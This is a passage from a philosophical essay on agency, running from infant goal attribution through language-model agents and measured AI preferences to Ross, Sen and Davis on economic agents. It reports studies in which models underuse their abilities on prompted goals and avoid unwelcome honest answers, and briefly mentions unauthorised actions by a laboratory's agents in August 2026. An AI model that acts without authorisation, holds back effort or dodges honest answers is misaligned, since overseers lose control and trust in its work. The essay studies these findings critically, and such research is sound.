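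The infants seem to have expected the circle to reach its goal by the most efficient available route, which is close to what an economist would expect. This does not mean that they attributed a mind to it. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which extends the finding to nine-month-olds, argues that babies start by explaining actions by their results and build explanations by mental states on top of that. For example, "to get to the other side" explains why the chicken crossed the road by the result of crossing, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state.

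Experiments with other objects have given mixed results. In 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported that five-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that moved by itself. Also in 2005, Kazunori Kamewari and colleagues found that babies of six and a half months expected efficient paths from a person and a humanoid robot, but not from a box. Csibra's *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003) had argued against theories that babies identify goal-directed actions by cues in the motion. In 2008 Csibra found that babies of six and a half months did attribute a goal to a box if it varied its route to the same target. Babies of that age may need some sign that an object could have gone another way, as well as an efficient path, before they attribute a goal to it.

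Babies do not always predict that an agent will take the efficient path. In 2011 Markus Paulus and colleagues showed nine-month-olds a figure that took a long route because the short one was blocked. When the short route opened, the babies looked toward the long route they had seen the figure take before. Looking longer at an inefficient action after it happens may therefore be easier for babies than predicting an efficient one.

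A larger failure concerns the related claim that babies prefer a shape that helps another shape up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2025, 37 laboratories reported that only about 49 per cent of more than 500 babies chose the helper. This casts doubt on the preference but not directly on the 1995 result, because a baby could understand what both shapes were doing and like them equally.

### A cue to agency and the thing itself

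Babies' expectations are sometimes cited to support the idea that agency is the rational pursuit of a goal, and it is interesting that something like this idea appears so early. But the circle on the screen had no goal; an animator chose its path. If the babies thought the circle was an agent, they were wrong, even though they predicted its path sensibly.

Efficiency can be a good cue to agency without being what makes something an agent, just as a wet umbrella is a good cue to rain. In a baby's surroundings, things that take the shortest way round obstacles are usually people or animals. Elsewhere the cue is less reliable. Light passing from air into water bends and takes the fastest route between two points, but nobody thinks it is an agent. Relying on the cue would also mean missing clumsy agents, including babies, who wave both arms at a toy before they manage to grasp it.

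Beier and Carey (2013) describe earlier work suggesting that babies also detect agents partly by whether something responds to what the babies do. A mobile tied to a baby's foot moves when the baby kicks. Babies often coo and smile at it, and the psychologist John Watson took this as a sign that they were treating it as a possible social partner. If he was right, the experiment that provides some of the best evidence of babies' own agency also leads them to attribute agency to an object that has none.

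### Agents already, or agents to a lesser degree

One response to the infant case is that babies are already agents. The mobile experiments support this, because some three-month-olds change their behavior within minutes when its effects change, without any help from evolution or a designer. They would probably also meet Dretske's conditions, if they learn to kick at the sight of a mobile because seeing it has coincided with being able to move it. But the babybot adapts in the same way. Anyone who counts the baby as an agent on this evidence alone must either count the babybot as a very simple agent or say what the baby has that the babybot lacks.

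Another answer is that babies are agents to a lesser degree. This fits Chai and Railton's profile, on which a baby would score low on planning and high on learning. A single ranking is harder to make sense of. The delivery robot with a map plans better than any baby but learned none of its own connections, so which is more of an agent depends on how much weight each capacity gets. The boy who discovered the mobile in 95 seconds was quicker at one task than the girl who was still exploring after six minutes, but that doesn't seem to make him more of an agent.

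Calling an infant "less of an agent" is more useful when we say which capacity we mean, because the phrase could describe several stages of development. Zaadnoordijk, Hunnius and colleagues argue in *What senses of agency can infants have?* that research on the sense of agency depends on how researchers define it. A baby might detect that a mobile moves when she kicks before she can predict its movement, and she might predict its movement before she thinks of herself as the cause.

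### Potential agents and untrained machines

A defender of the economic definition could say instead that babies are *potential* agents, who will have consistent preferences when they grow up. Aristotle distinguished a person who could learn grammar from one who knows it but isn't using it. On this view, a sleeping adult is like the person who knows grammar, and a baby is like the one who could learn it. But a potential agent is not yet an agent, just as a medical student is a potential doctor but can't yet prescribe drugs. The defender therefore has to concede that the baby is not an agent, which is hard to accept of a three-month-old who has learned to work a mobile.

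Denying agency to infants who lack consistent preferences might be more plausible for newborns than for older infants. In 1999 Philippe Rochat and Tricia Striano reported that two-month-olds, unlike newborns, behaved differently when their sucking controlled a sound than when the sound was random. But in 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that babies less than three days old changed the timing of their sucking to hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. If that is right, even newborns have at least one preference and can act on it.

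The idea of potential agency also has trouble with machines. A neural network with random weights can't do anything useful, but training might turn it into a system that plans and pursues goals, so it might be a potential agent too. We can't rule it out just because engineers have to train it while a baby develops by herself, since a baby left alone would die and a machine can carry its own learning rule. Spisak and colleagues' network, for example, starts with random weights and needs only a simulated body and a mobile to begin learning which limb is connected to the mobile.

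The fact that a baby will normally become an agent distinguishes it from a file of random numbers that nobody plans to use, but may not distinguish it from an untrained network that engineers are about to train. The same network could become a chess player or an image classifier, but once engineers have fixed the training program and scheduled the run, its future may be as predictable as the baby's. The baby needs a family and years of care to develop, while the network needs a working data centre, and it is not clear why only the first should count as normal conditions.

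Unlike the file, the baby already moves without prompting, notices some of the effects and changes her movements accordingly. A network whose learning rule is already running at least changes what it does in response to results, so anyone who calls the baby an agent because of how she kicks needs some other reason to exclude the network.

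## Machines: from thermostats to language-model agents

Engineers usually switch off a network's learning rule before anyone uses the network. A chess program on a phone or a customer-service chatbot therefore normally runs on fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and can't learn by changing itself as a kicking baby does. Some, but not all, machines with fixed weights can still change what they do when their actions have new effects.

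### From a chess program to a model with tools

A conventional chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies and so on for several turns, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Its actions are its moves, and its goal is easy to find because a programmer wrote down the values of a win, a draw and a loss. A program that is far ahead avoids stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, because stalemate is a draw. If stalemate became a win for the side that forced it, and an engineer updated the program's rules, the program would aim for stalemates in its next game. It passes the adaptation test because it works out the new strategy by itself, provided that someone updates its rules.

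Without search, a chess network can still learn to pick good moves from the position alone, as AlphaGo's policy network did in Go. Its actions are still moves, and assuming that it wants to win still predicts most of them. But if the stalemate rule changes after training ends, the network will keep avoiding stalemates unless engineers train it further, because nothing on the board shows that the rule has changed.

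A frozen policy can also look more adaptive than it is. Suppose engineers train two policies in a row of three squares where the cheese is always on the left. One learns to go left and the other learns to go wherever it sees cheese, but their training records are identical. When someone moves the cheese to the right, the first policy misses it and the second gets it. Yet neither policy has changed its rule, and the second would walk away from the cheese if someone swapped its left and right controls.

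A language model's action is harder to identify. The model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If each token is an action, the most natural goal is to predict how a text continues, which is the goal of the first stage of training. If the whole reply is the action, better candidates are answering the question or pleasing the reader, which later training rewards. In the first stage, the model's guesses don't affect what comes next, because someone has already written the text. By Butlin's standard, a model at that stage is closer to the image classifier AlexNet than to the program that plays Atari games.

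A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or edit a file. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. Unlike the frozen chess network, the model therefore has access to the results of its earlier actions. These actions have effects outside the conversation, and the goal is usually given in the prompt, the text the model starts with.

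### Learning within a prompt

Suppose a language model controls the robot with the swapped wheel wires and is prompted to steer it to a light on the left. The model sends the command "turn left", and the next report shows the light further to the left. It tries again with the same result, infers that the commands are reversed, and sends "turn right". From then on it steers correctly without any change to its weights, a process researchers call in-context learning.

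Whether the model has passed the adaptation test depends on what we call its policy. Let θ be the weights, h the text so far, x the latest report and a the next command. The model computes

$$P_\theta(a \mid h, x)$$

If the policy is this whole function, from everything in the text to the next command, then it is the same before and after the experimenter swaps the wires, and the model fails. But we could also say that the policy is the rule from reports to commands at a given point in the run:

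$$\pi_h(a \mid x) = P_\theta(a \mid h, x)$$

At the start, this rule outputs "turn left" when the report is "the light is on the left". After two failures have made h longer, it outputs "turn right" for the same report. The output changed because the commands had different effects, so the model passes.

The first reading is coherent but would exclude too much. Someone who knew enough physics could write a mouse's choices as a fixed function of the brain it was born with and everything that has happened to it since. Slippery ice would not change that function either, but only lengthen its input, and nobody concludes from this that mice can't adapt. Anyone who wants the test to include learners therefore has reason to prefer the second reading.

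On that reading, though, only a particular run of the model adapts. When the run ends, the software normally discards h, and the next run begins with the same wrong guess about the wires. A mouse, by contrast, keeps what it has learned from one day to the next. If developers give the model a file for notes, the adaptation lasts as long as the file does, but the system boundary then has to include the file.

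Training may also have prepared the model for reversed controls, since people have written plenty about them. A model that had learned only how to handle reversed controls would resemble a thermostat whose designers had anticipated the cooler. An experimenter could test how many kinds of change the model can cope with by trying less familiar ones, such as commands that reverse after every third turn.

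*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the adaptation test. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move step by step through grids with walls to reach a goal square. Its steps were less accurate in larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were steps towards the key.

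So in most runs the model left out a step that no longer served its goal, with no change to its weights. The exceptions may reflect its training text, in which keys are usually worth having. However, the model had access to the whole grid, and the prompt explained the symbols, so the model could infer without trial and error that the key was useless. A harder test would keep a door that looks locked but opens without a key, and count how many times the model fetches the key before it stops doing so.

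Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. With these they could recover a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Probes can therefore help to distinguish a system that walks into a wall because its map is wrong from one that is not heading for the goal. Someone who watched only the moves could not tell which was the case.

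### Whether measured preferences belong to the model

A prompt can give a model a goal for one task, but researchers disagree about whether models also have preferences of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models chose between pairs of these, with only "A" or "B" as possible answers, and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that

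$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \quad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \quad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

came as close as possible to the model's choices. Here d is the gap between the two averages, s combines the two spreads, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model should therefore almost always choose x when d is large compared with s, and choose each half the time when d is zero.

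The fitted utilities also helped predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some results were disturbing. According to its fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. With a four-point scale that had no middle option, the model again favoured some countries. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", the model chose that answer for every pair.

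This result weakens the claim that the model values some lives far more than others, but does not quite refute it. Training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whenever it can, and *Utility Engineering* had already noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings and did not estimate how many lives the model would trade for one. Still, a person who values two lives equally but has to choose between them might pick the same one each time for some trivial reason, so a regular pattern of forced choices can't show how much the chooser cares.

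Khan and colleagues found similar instability. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

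Averaging over different wordings does not remove this problem. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that the method in *Utility Engineering* treats leftover inconsistencies as random variation. If the inconsistencies depend on the wording instead, averaging may produce a consistent ranking that the model would not give under any single wording.

Some of the apparent coherence also comes from how language models work. A model that answers with a single token gives each option i a score z_i, and picks it with probability

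$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that this is the same formula economists use for a consumer who maximises utility with some random error, with the scores as utilities. Every language model therefore counts as a noisy utility maximiser on any one menu, whatever its scores. The real test is whether an option keeps its score when its position in the list or its label changes.

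Training may make a language model even more consistent. Developers commonly tune the model with a reward model, a second network that scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that assuming preferences follow such scores is stricter than GARP and rules out cycles. A model tuned this way could become more consistent than the people who judged its answers.

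In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and required them to do whatever they chose, which made the choices matter a little more. In one experiment, a model could do a task a certain number of times or twice as many, with numbers ranging from 5 to 160 for most tasks. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When output length was the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The difference was larger in more capable models, though this trend was not statistically significant among models that did not reason before answering.

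In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. Wang and colleagues then used a larger set to estimate how particular features affected the choices. They reported the effects in Elo points, as in chess ratings. The last column converts these into the chance that a model chooses a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question at the reference level.

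| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| The wording is obscene | −463 | 7% |

The models labelled these features themselves and agreed only moderately about them, so the numbers are rough. More capable models had fewer preference cycles among the questions. Part of that trend comes from weaker models' tendency to pick whichever option is in a certain position. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong tendency to do this, the trend weakened for the questions and was no longer significant for a separate set of work tasks. They prefer to keep those models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is fair as a measure of coherence, but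 cycles caused by a habit of answering "A" don't show that a model wants conflicting things.

### Whether models use their abilities for the goal they get

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, leave aside what models prefer and ask how fully they use their abilities for a goal in the prompt. A weak model may fail a task while doing its best, and a strong one may do well without trying very hard. They therefore define goal-directedness as

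$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where the first term on top is the model's average result, π₀ acts at random, and π*_c is the best policy available to a system with this model's abilities.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading has an error of about 10 per cent. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. A random pair averages 16 centimetres, and the best pair reaches 18. If the model could average 17.8 by measuring as carefully as it can, but actually averages 17.2, it gains 1.2 centimetres over a random pair out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 0.67. To find out how carefully a model can measure, the researchers had it do nothing but measure a block, recorded the errors, and simulated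 the towers it would build with errors of that size.

They tested eight models in the spring of 2025, with three to five blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but did not do so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

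Rajcic and Søgaard accept that separating ability from willingness could resolve some of their odd cases, such as the mouse in a maze without cheese, but their objection about the grain of goals still applies. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that traded a centimetre of height for a quicker answer could serve all its goals perfectly and still score well below 1. The score therefore measures commitment to the goal in the prompt, and a low score does not show that a model lacks goals.

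Looking inside the model may not settle what its goal is either. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. The mouse is searching for cheese, but it need not have any internal representation of cheese as such, because its goal depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. They propose putting systems in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. This would avoid some arbitrary choices, but an observer can't identify persistence without some idea of what the system is persisting in. Someone who watched a model measure blocks for an hour would still have to decide whether it was persisting with the tower or stuck in a loop. Everitt and colleagues did find weaker models stuck in loops.

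Even so, language models can complete some long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A long horizon shows that a model can keep working towards a goal, but not how much of its ability it uses. METR also explained unauthorised actions by a laboratory's agents in August 2026 in terms of the agents' goals.

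### Goals that someone else assigned

Whether a system pursues a goal does not depend on where the goal came from. A sceptic could still object that a machine's goals are not its own, because an engineer chose what the chess program should value and a user typed the agent's task into a prompt. But a courier who delivers a parcel because her employer told her to is acting too, and much of what babies want comes from evolution.

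Wang and colleagues also question whether people assigned all of these goals. Companies sell models to do tedious work, so they have little reason to train an aversion to it. The models also strongly preferred what the researchers call leisure. When the researchers let models write about anything, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of 400 essays contemplative. The researchers then used such writing to derive 20 questions that would prompt it, and nearly every model preferred these to real people's questions.

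The models' preference for leisure questions may partly be a preference for polished wording. The models also preferred well-written questions, and an automated process wrote the leisure questions, while people on Quora wrote the others. Wang and colleagues could not tell at which stage of training the preferences arose, because they had no access to models from before the final stages. They suspect that the reluctance to give unwelcome answers comes from training models to win approval, which could produce that reluctance without anyone intending it.

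The argument is stronger if it concerns who can change a goal. The courier can decide that the job is not worth it and resign. In *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, it was the researchers who revised the model's preferences. They retrained it to share those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to cases outside the training. Chai and Railton's observation that natural agents revise their final goals would count against such a model, unless it could also revise its goals for reasons of its own. But it would also count against a beaver, which probably can't decide to stop caring about deep water.

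### Having no stake in the outcome

Another objection is that nothing is at stake for a machine. A chess program is no worse off when it loses, nor is a model when it builds a poor tower. Wang and colleagues answer that their models faced real consequences because the models had to do the tasks they chose. But it is unclear whether converting 160 temperatures burdens a model at all. The researchers measured effort by the number of tokens, but acknowledged that they had no better account of what exertion might be for a model.

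They also cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. A person who strongly preferred one outcome would normally work harder to get it. If the finding holds up, a model can rank outcomes without the ranking affecting its effort, which supports the sceptic's premise.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow, because people often act without a stake in the particular outcome. A judge must have no stake in the case before her, yet she still acts when she gives a ruling. The sceptic could reply that she has a stake in other things, such as her health and reputation, while a machine has a stake in nothing. But then the objection is about what kind of thing can be an agent, and the sceptic needs a theory to support it, such as one based on self-maintenance. The economic definition requires only a ranking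 of outcomes, so a sceptic who accepts it can't use this argument.

### Imitating human text

Language models learned from human writing, so their apparent wants might belong to characters they imitate. Ajayi and colleagues describe the view, which they trace to Murray Shanahan and others, that a model is a mixture of countless possible characters with no stable identity. Some of their results fit this view. In 89 per cent of comparisons about life and species, models that reasoned before answering chose an outcome steadily more often as it improved, but this happened in only 39 per cent of comparisons about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing the disagreements in their training text.

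One comparison of two versions of the model GLM-4.5 does not show that later training turns this mixture into a single character, because the researchers scored the versions differently. The version that had only learned to predict text passed the test in 10.1 per cent of comparisons, while the finished model passed in 79.5 per cent without reasoning. For the first version, the researchers used exact probabilities, which will often contain a tiny dip and so fail the test. For the finished model, they counted 20 choices at each level. When all 20 go the same way at several levels in a row, the result is a flat line, which passes. On a measure of how closely the choices followed a steady trend, both versions scored about 0.96.

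Imitation does not rule out agency. An actor who takes someone's wallet while playing a thief has still taken it, and a model that deletes a file while playing a careless assistant has still deleted it. Children also learn much of what they do by copying. A mimic that only replayed a script would keep sending the wrong command after the experimenter swapped the robot's wires. But a model imitating a person who is trying to reach the light has to change its commands when that person would, so it has to respond to what the commands do.

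Imitation does make it uncertain which system the agent is. Khan and colleagues had models judge the same cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and changing the role significantly shifted the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. People also judge differently in different jobs, but they keep the same memory and body. A company can run the same weights as thousands of characters at once, each with its own prompt and record of what its commands have done. If a run that learns about the swapped wires is an agent, it may be one of thousands that share its weights, and most of the others will not have learned about the wires.

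## Whether insects or people are the standard case of an agent

The philosopher of economics Don Ross counts something as an agent for as long as a utility function fits its choices. If one set of weights runs as thousands of characters, a single run, all the runs together and the company that sells them would each count as an agent whenever they meet that condition. Ross applies the same rule to people and concludes that they are poor examples of agents. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he argued that philosophers had started from the wrong case, a mentally and emotionally competent adult, and that the standard cases should be simple goal-seeking systems governed by feedback, such as insects. In his view, people are agents only by extension, as companies and countries are.

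### The argument for insects

Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, defines an agent as anything whose behaviour fits a small set of consistency conditions well. This leaves open what the agent is made of and how long it lasts. Small contradictions are tolerable because economists have techniques for handling them. But Ross thinks we should stop calling a system an agent if its goals contradict each other throughout its behaviour, because we could have no evidence that it was pursuing those goals.

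The argument also needs the premise that people are inconsistent over time. Psychologists often describe the present value v of a reward A after a delay D with the formula

$$v = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where k measures impatience. Suppose a very impatient woman, with a k of 1 per day, can have 60 dollars on one day or 100 dollars the day after. Five days in advance, the 60 dollars are worth 60/6 = 10 to her and the 100 dollars are worth 100/7 = 14.3, so she plans to wait. When the first day arrives, the 60 dollars are worth 60 and the 100 dollars only 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. She has reversed her preference although the rewards are the same. This would not happen if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage.

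According to Ross, an insect does not reverse its preferences, so one utility function can describe it for its whole life. A person fits any one function only for a while, like a country that changes its trade policy with each government. If the best examples of agents are those that fit the definition most closely, insects are better examples than people.

People do behave consistently for long periods, but Ross attributes much of this to their surroundings. Friends expect them to stay in character, and a bank will lower their credit rating if they overspend. A steady record of saving may therefore be due as much to the bank as to the saver.

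The claim about insects is weaker than it looks. Bees and ants, like people, can change their preference between two options when a worse third one is added, and some of the digger wasps Fabre studied gave up their routine. An insect's preferences can also change as it develops. A caterpillar that eats leaves may become a butterfly that drinks nectar. Ross could fit one utility function to an insect's whole life by including its stage of development, but he could do the same for a person by including age and circumstances.

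### Agents as a theoretical construction

Ross's later defence, in *The Economic Agent* (2012), depends less on insects. He calls economic agency "a theoretical construction". For him, an agent is just a reference point to which an economist attaches a utility function. He compares agency to income. A man knows his salary from his payslip, but his income, as economists define it, is the most he could have spent that year and still been as wealthy at the end as at the beginning. If he earned 40,000 dollars but his investments lost 5,000, his income was 35,000, which no payslip shows. Nobody thinks economists should therefore abandon the concept of income, and Ross thinks they shouldn't abandon the concept of an agent either.

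Economists once thought of agents differently. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons treated the agent as the side of a human being concerned with material wants. By the 1940s, Paul Samuelson was trying to derive preferences from total market demand, with no need for individual agents. Ross thinks economists had good reason to bring agents back, partly because game theorists have to distinguish players with different goals and strategies. But these players are often companies.

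His best evidence comes from research on trade. The "gravity model" predicts the trade between two countries from their incomes, their populations and the distance between them. It worked for years, but economists accepted it as proper theory only when they could derive it from rational behaviour by countries. They did not insist on also deriving the behaviour of countries from the choices of people.

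Ross also considers what he takes to be the best argument against his view. When a household makes inconsistent choices, economists often split it into a husband and a wife with separate utility functions. They divide companies and countries in a similar way but usually stop at individual people, which suggests that people are the standard case. Ross replies that this would follow only if economists also trusted models of individuals over equally successful models of larger units, and he finds no such habit. Some researchers also divide the person, describing a smoker as a contest between a short-term interest in a cigarette and a long-term interest in quitting.

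This is a good reply as far as prediction goes. Yet Ross agrees that economists judging a policy should look at its effects on people, because people's welfare is what most of us care about. This moral reason gives people a special place in economics, which they would keep even if insects fitted the definition of an agent better.

### Davis's objections

Ross reports that the economist John Davis thinks this conception of an agent has to change. Davis argues that economic agents lack essential properties of human individuals, so economics needs fundamental reform if it is to explain human behaviour. As Ross reconstructs his reasoning, Davis is responding to an argument that other economists accept. They assume that economic agents must be human selves and that individual willpower is not the main cause of how people behave, and they conclude that selves have no real effect on economic life.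 Davis accepts the point about willpower but finds the conclusion unbelievable, so he rejects the conception of agents that led to it. Ross also rejects the conclusion, but he blames the assumption that economic agents must be selves. Dropping that assumption lets him keep the existing conception of economic agents and still hold that selves affect economic life.

That answers the argument but leaves another of Davis's questions open. In 2001 Davis had defined agency as the power to initiate events and bring them about, and asked how economists could tell who has this power. Economists distinguish individuals by their preferences, but he argued that we must already have identified a person in some other way to know that certain preferences are hers. His example was Gary Becker's model of the family, in which the husband's preferences stand for everyone's. The model describes the family the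 same way whether the husband imposes his wishes or the others share them. Ross can call the household one agent in both cases, which may be enough to predict what it buys, but not to find out who decided.

Davis (2007), in *Review of Economic Theory and Cognitive Science by Don Ross*, also questions Ross's two reasons for defining agents by their consistency. One is that a system with cyclical preferences would lose everything to a money pump and disappear from the market. Davis replies that a system could act for a long time on principles that eventually ruin it, as many gamblers do.

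Ross's other reason for treating insects as the standard case is that agents keep themselves stable by responding to feedback. Davis objects that stable preferences do not amount to feedback. The program that always spends half its budget on each good makes perfectly consistent choices but never checks what they achieve. If insects have both, they are a convenient example for Ross, but they don't show that the two always go together.

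Finally, Davis asks why, if countries are agents and people are like countries, people should not be agents too. Ross can reply that people are agents in an extended sense and for limited periods, which brings the two positions close together. Both also think that a person's unity depends on social life, and Davis says he sympathises with the goals of Ross's argument.

### A promise to a dead man

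Ross complains that people are not consistent enough, whereas the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that consistency was too little to ask of them. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised economists for using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes. He thought a person who had no use for these distinctions could be entirely consistent in her choices and still be "a bit of a fool".

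Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. You feel sympathy when another person's good or bad fortune affects how well off you feel. You act from commitment when you do something because you think you should, even though another option would be better for you.

Suppose a woman promised her dying uncle that she would burn his diaries unread. Nobody else knows about the promise, and a collector offers her 5,000 dollars for the diaries. Measured by how well her own life goes, selling is worth 8 to her and burning is worth 2. She burns them. Her uncle is dead, so she can't be doing it to enjoy his relief, and no one would think less of her for selling. She has acted against the ranking of what is best for her.

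An economist can reply that the ranking left something out, perhaps the guilt she would feel about breaking the promise. If that guilt counts as −10, selling is worth 8 − 10 = −2, and burning is the better choice. A thought experiment can test this explanation. If a harmless pill could make her forget the promise, selling would be worth 8 again, and she should take the pill. But if she is committed to keeping her word, she will refuse it, because forgetting a promise does not release her from it.

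The economist could then attach the value to keeping the promise, whatever she feels about it. If this adds 10 to burning the diaries, burning scores 12 and selling scores 8. Any addition above 6 would fit her choice, and if she had sold the diaries, the economist could have picked an addition below 6. But the economist can check the number against her other choices, so this is not quite the same as finding a utility function to fit any behaviour. If she would sell for 50,000 dollars, and breaks similar promises at about the same price, the function has some predictive value.

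If we accept this reply, the function no longer measures her welfare. An economist who inferred her welfare from her choice would wrongly conclude that burning the diaries left her better off than an extra 5,000 dollars would have. The number 12 also doesn't show why she burned them. A woman who simply enjoyed bonfires could have the same score, but she might make different choices about burning other things.

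Some commitments can't be written into an ordinary utility function. The woman might like money but refuse any sum that came with even a one-in-a-billion risk of someone reading the diaries. She would then violate the continuity axiom, as the commuter would if she refused to cycle whenever there was any risk of rain. According to the abstract of *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. The woman could have one ranking for her own welfare, another for what she owes people, and a metaranking that puts the second above the first.

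Ross could accept nearly all of this as a description of people, but he would deny that economists need it whenever they use the word "agent". Sen's case shows that the economic test leaves out why the woman acted, which matters a great deal if an agent is someone who acts for reasons. It doesn't show that she fails the test, because it doesn't show that she is inconsistent.

### Putting the utility function inside the agent

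*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* keeps utility in the definition but requires the system itself to use it. An agent must be able to build a model of its surroundings, use the model to work out the likely results of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. In the paper's example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus needs a copy of her model for each option to compare the likely results. The paper argues that a purely quantum system could not be an agent, partly because quantum theory forbids copying unknown states.

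This definition excludes an ordinary thermostat and probably the starfish, which Ross considers an agent although it has no brain. The definition is so strict because it is meant to capture the way people deliberate. The paper also argues that a realistic agent in a complex environment could not rely on a table that lists the best action for every situation. With 20 features that can each take ten values, the table would need 10²⁰ entries. That is a good reason to expect that anything able to cope with a city uses a model. But a starfish may need to distinguish only a few situations, and the argument doesn't show that a system with a short table is not an agent.

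Putting the utility function inside the agent also makes Sen's objection harder to answer. An economist who describes behaviour from outside can add 10 points of utility for keeping a promise. On the model-based definition, the woman must weigh the promise against the money, and if she never considered selling, she did not. She would still be an agent, because the definition requires only the ability to compare options, but she would have kept her promise, one of the most deliberate things she ever did, without using that ability.

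### Whether agency is a natural kind

The quantum paper allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency. Some writers on AI safety go further and deny that agency is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world regardless of our interests. Weeds, unlike gold, are not a natural kind, since a dandelion is a weed on a lawn and a vegetable in a kitchen garden.

Derek Parfit held a similar view of personal identity. He thought once we know how someone's memories, character and body continue over time, there is no deeper fact about whether she is the same person. In the same way, once we know what a starfish senses, how it responds and whether it learns, there may be nothing left to discover about whether it is really an agent.

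Critics reply that this sets the standard for natural kinds too high, since biological species have blurred edges too. On a more relaxed view, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is natural enough if it is useful in a successful science. Even by that standard, a good category should let us infer some properties from others. We can infer a ring's density and melting point from the fact that it is pure gold, but we can't infer from the consistency of a system's choices whether it learns, has a model of its surroundings or can keep a promise. So consistent systems don't seem to form a useful kind for studying those properties, though they may form one for predicting demand.

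### A dispute about the world or about a word

Much of the dispute is about how to use the word "agent", because the underlying points don't contradict each other. Without using the word, Ross could still say that one utility function describes an insect for longer than it describes a person. Davis could still ask who has the power to bring events about, and Sen could still say that people sometimes act on commitments that leave them worse off.

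Some factual disagreements would remain, such as how stable insects' preferences are and whether the parts of a person make better economic agents than the whole. Davis asks why the parts should have stable preferences if social life keeps changing the preferences of the whole person. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed that people reverse their preferences because an impatient brain system competes with a patient one, each with its own steady rate of discounting. Ross reports that researchers took later brain scans as evidence against this. He thinks we can still describe a smoker's competing interests from her behaviour, even if they don't correspond to separate parts of her brain.

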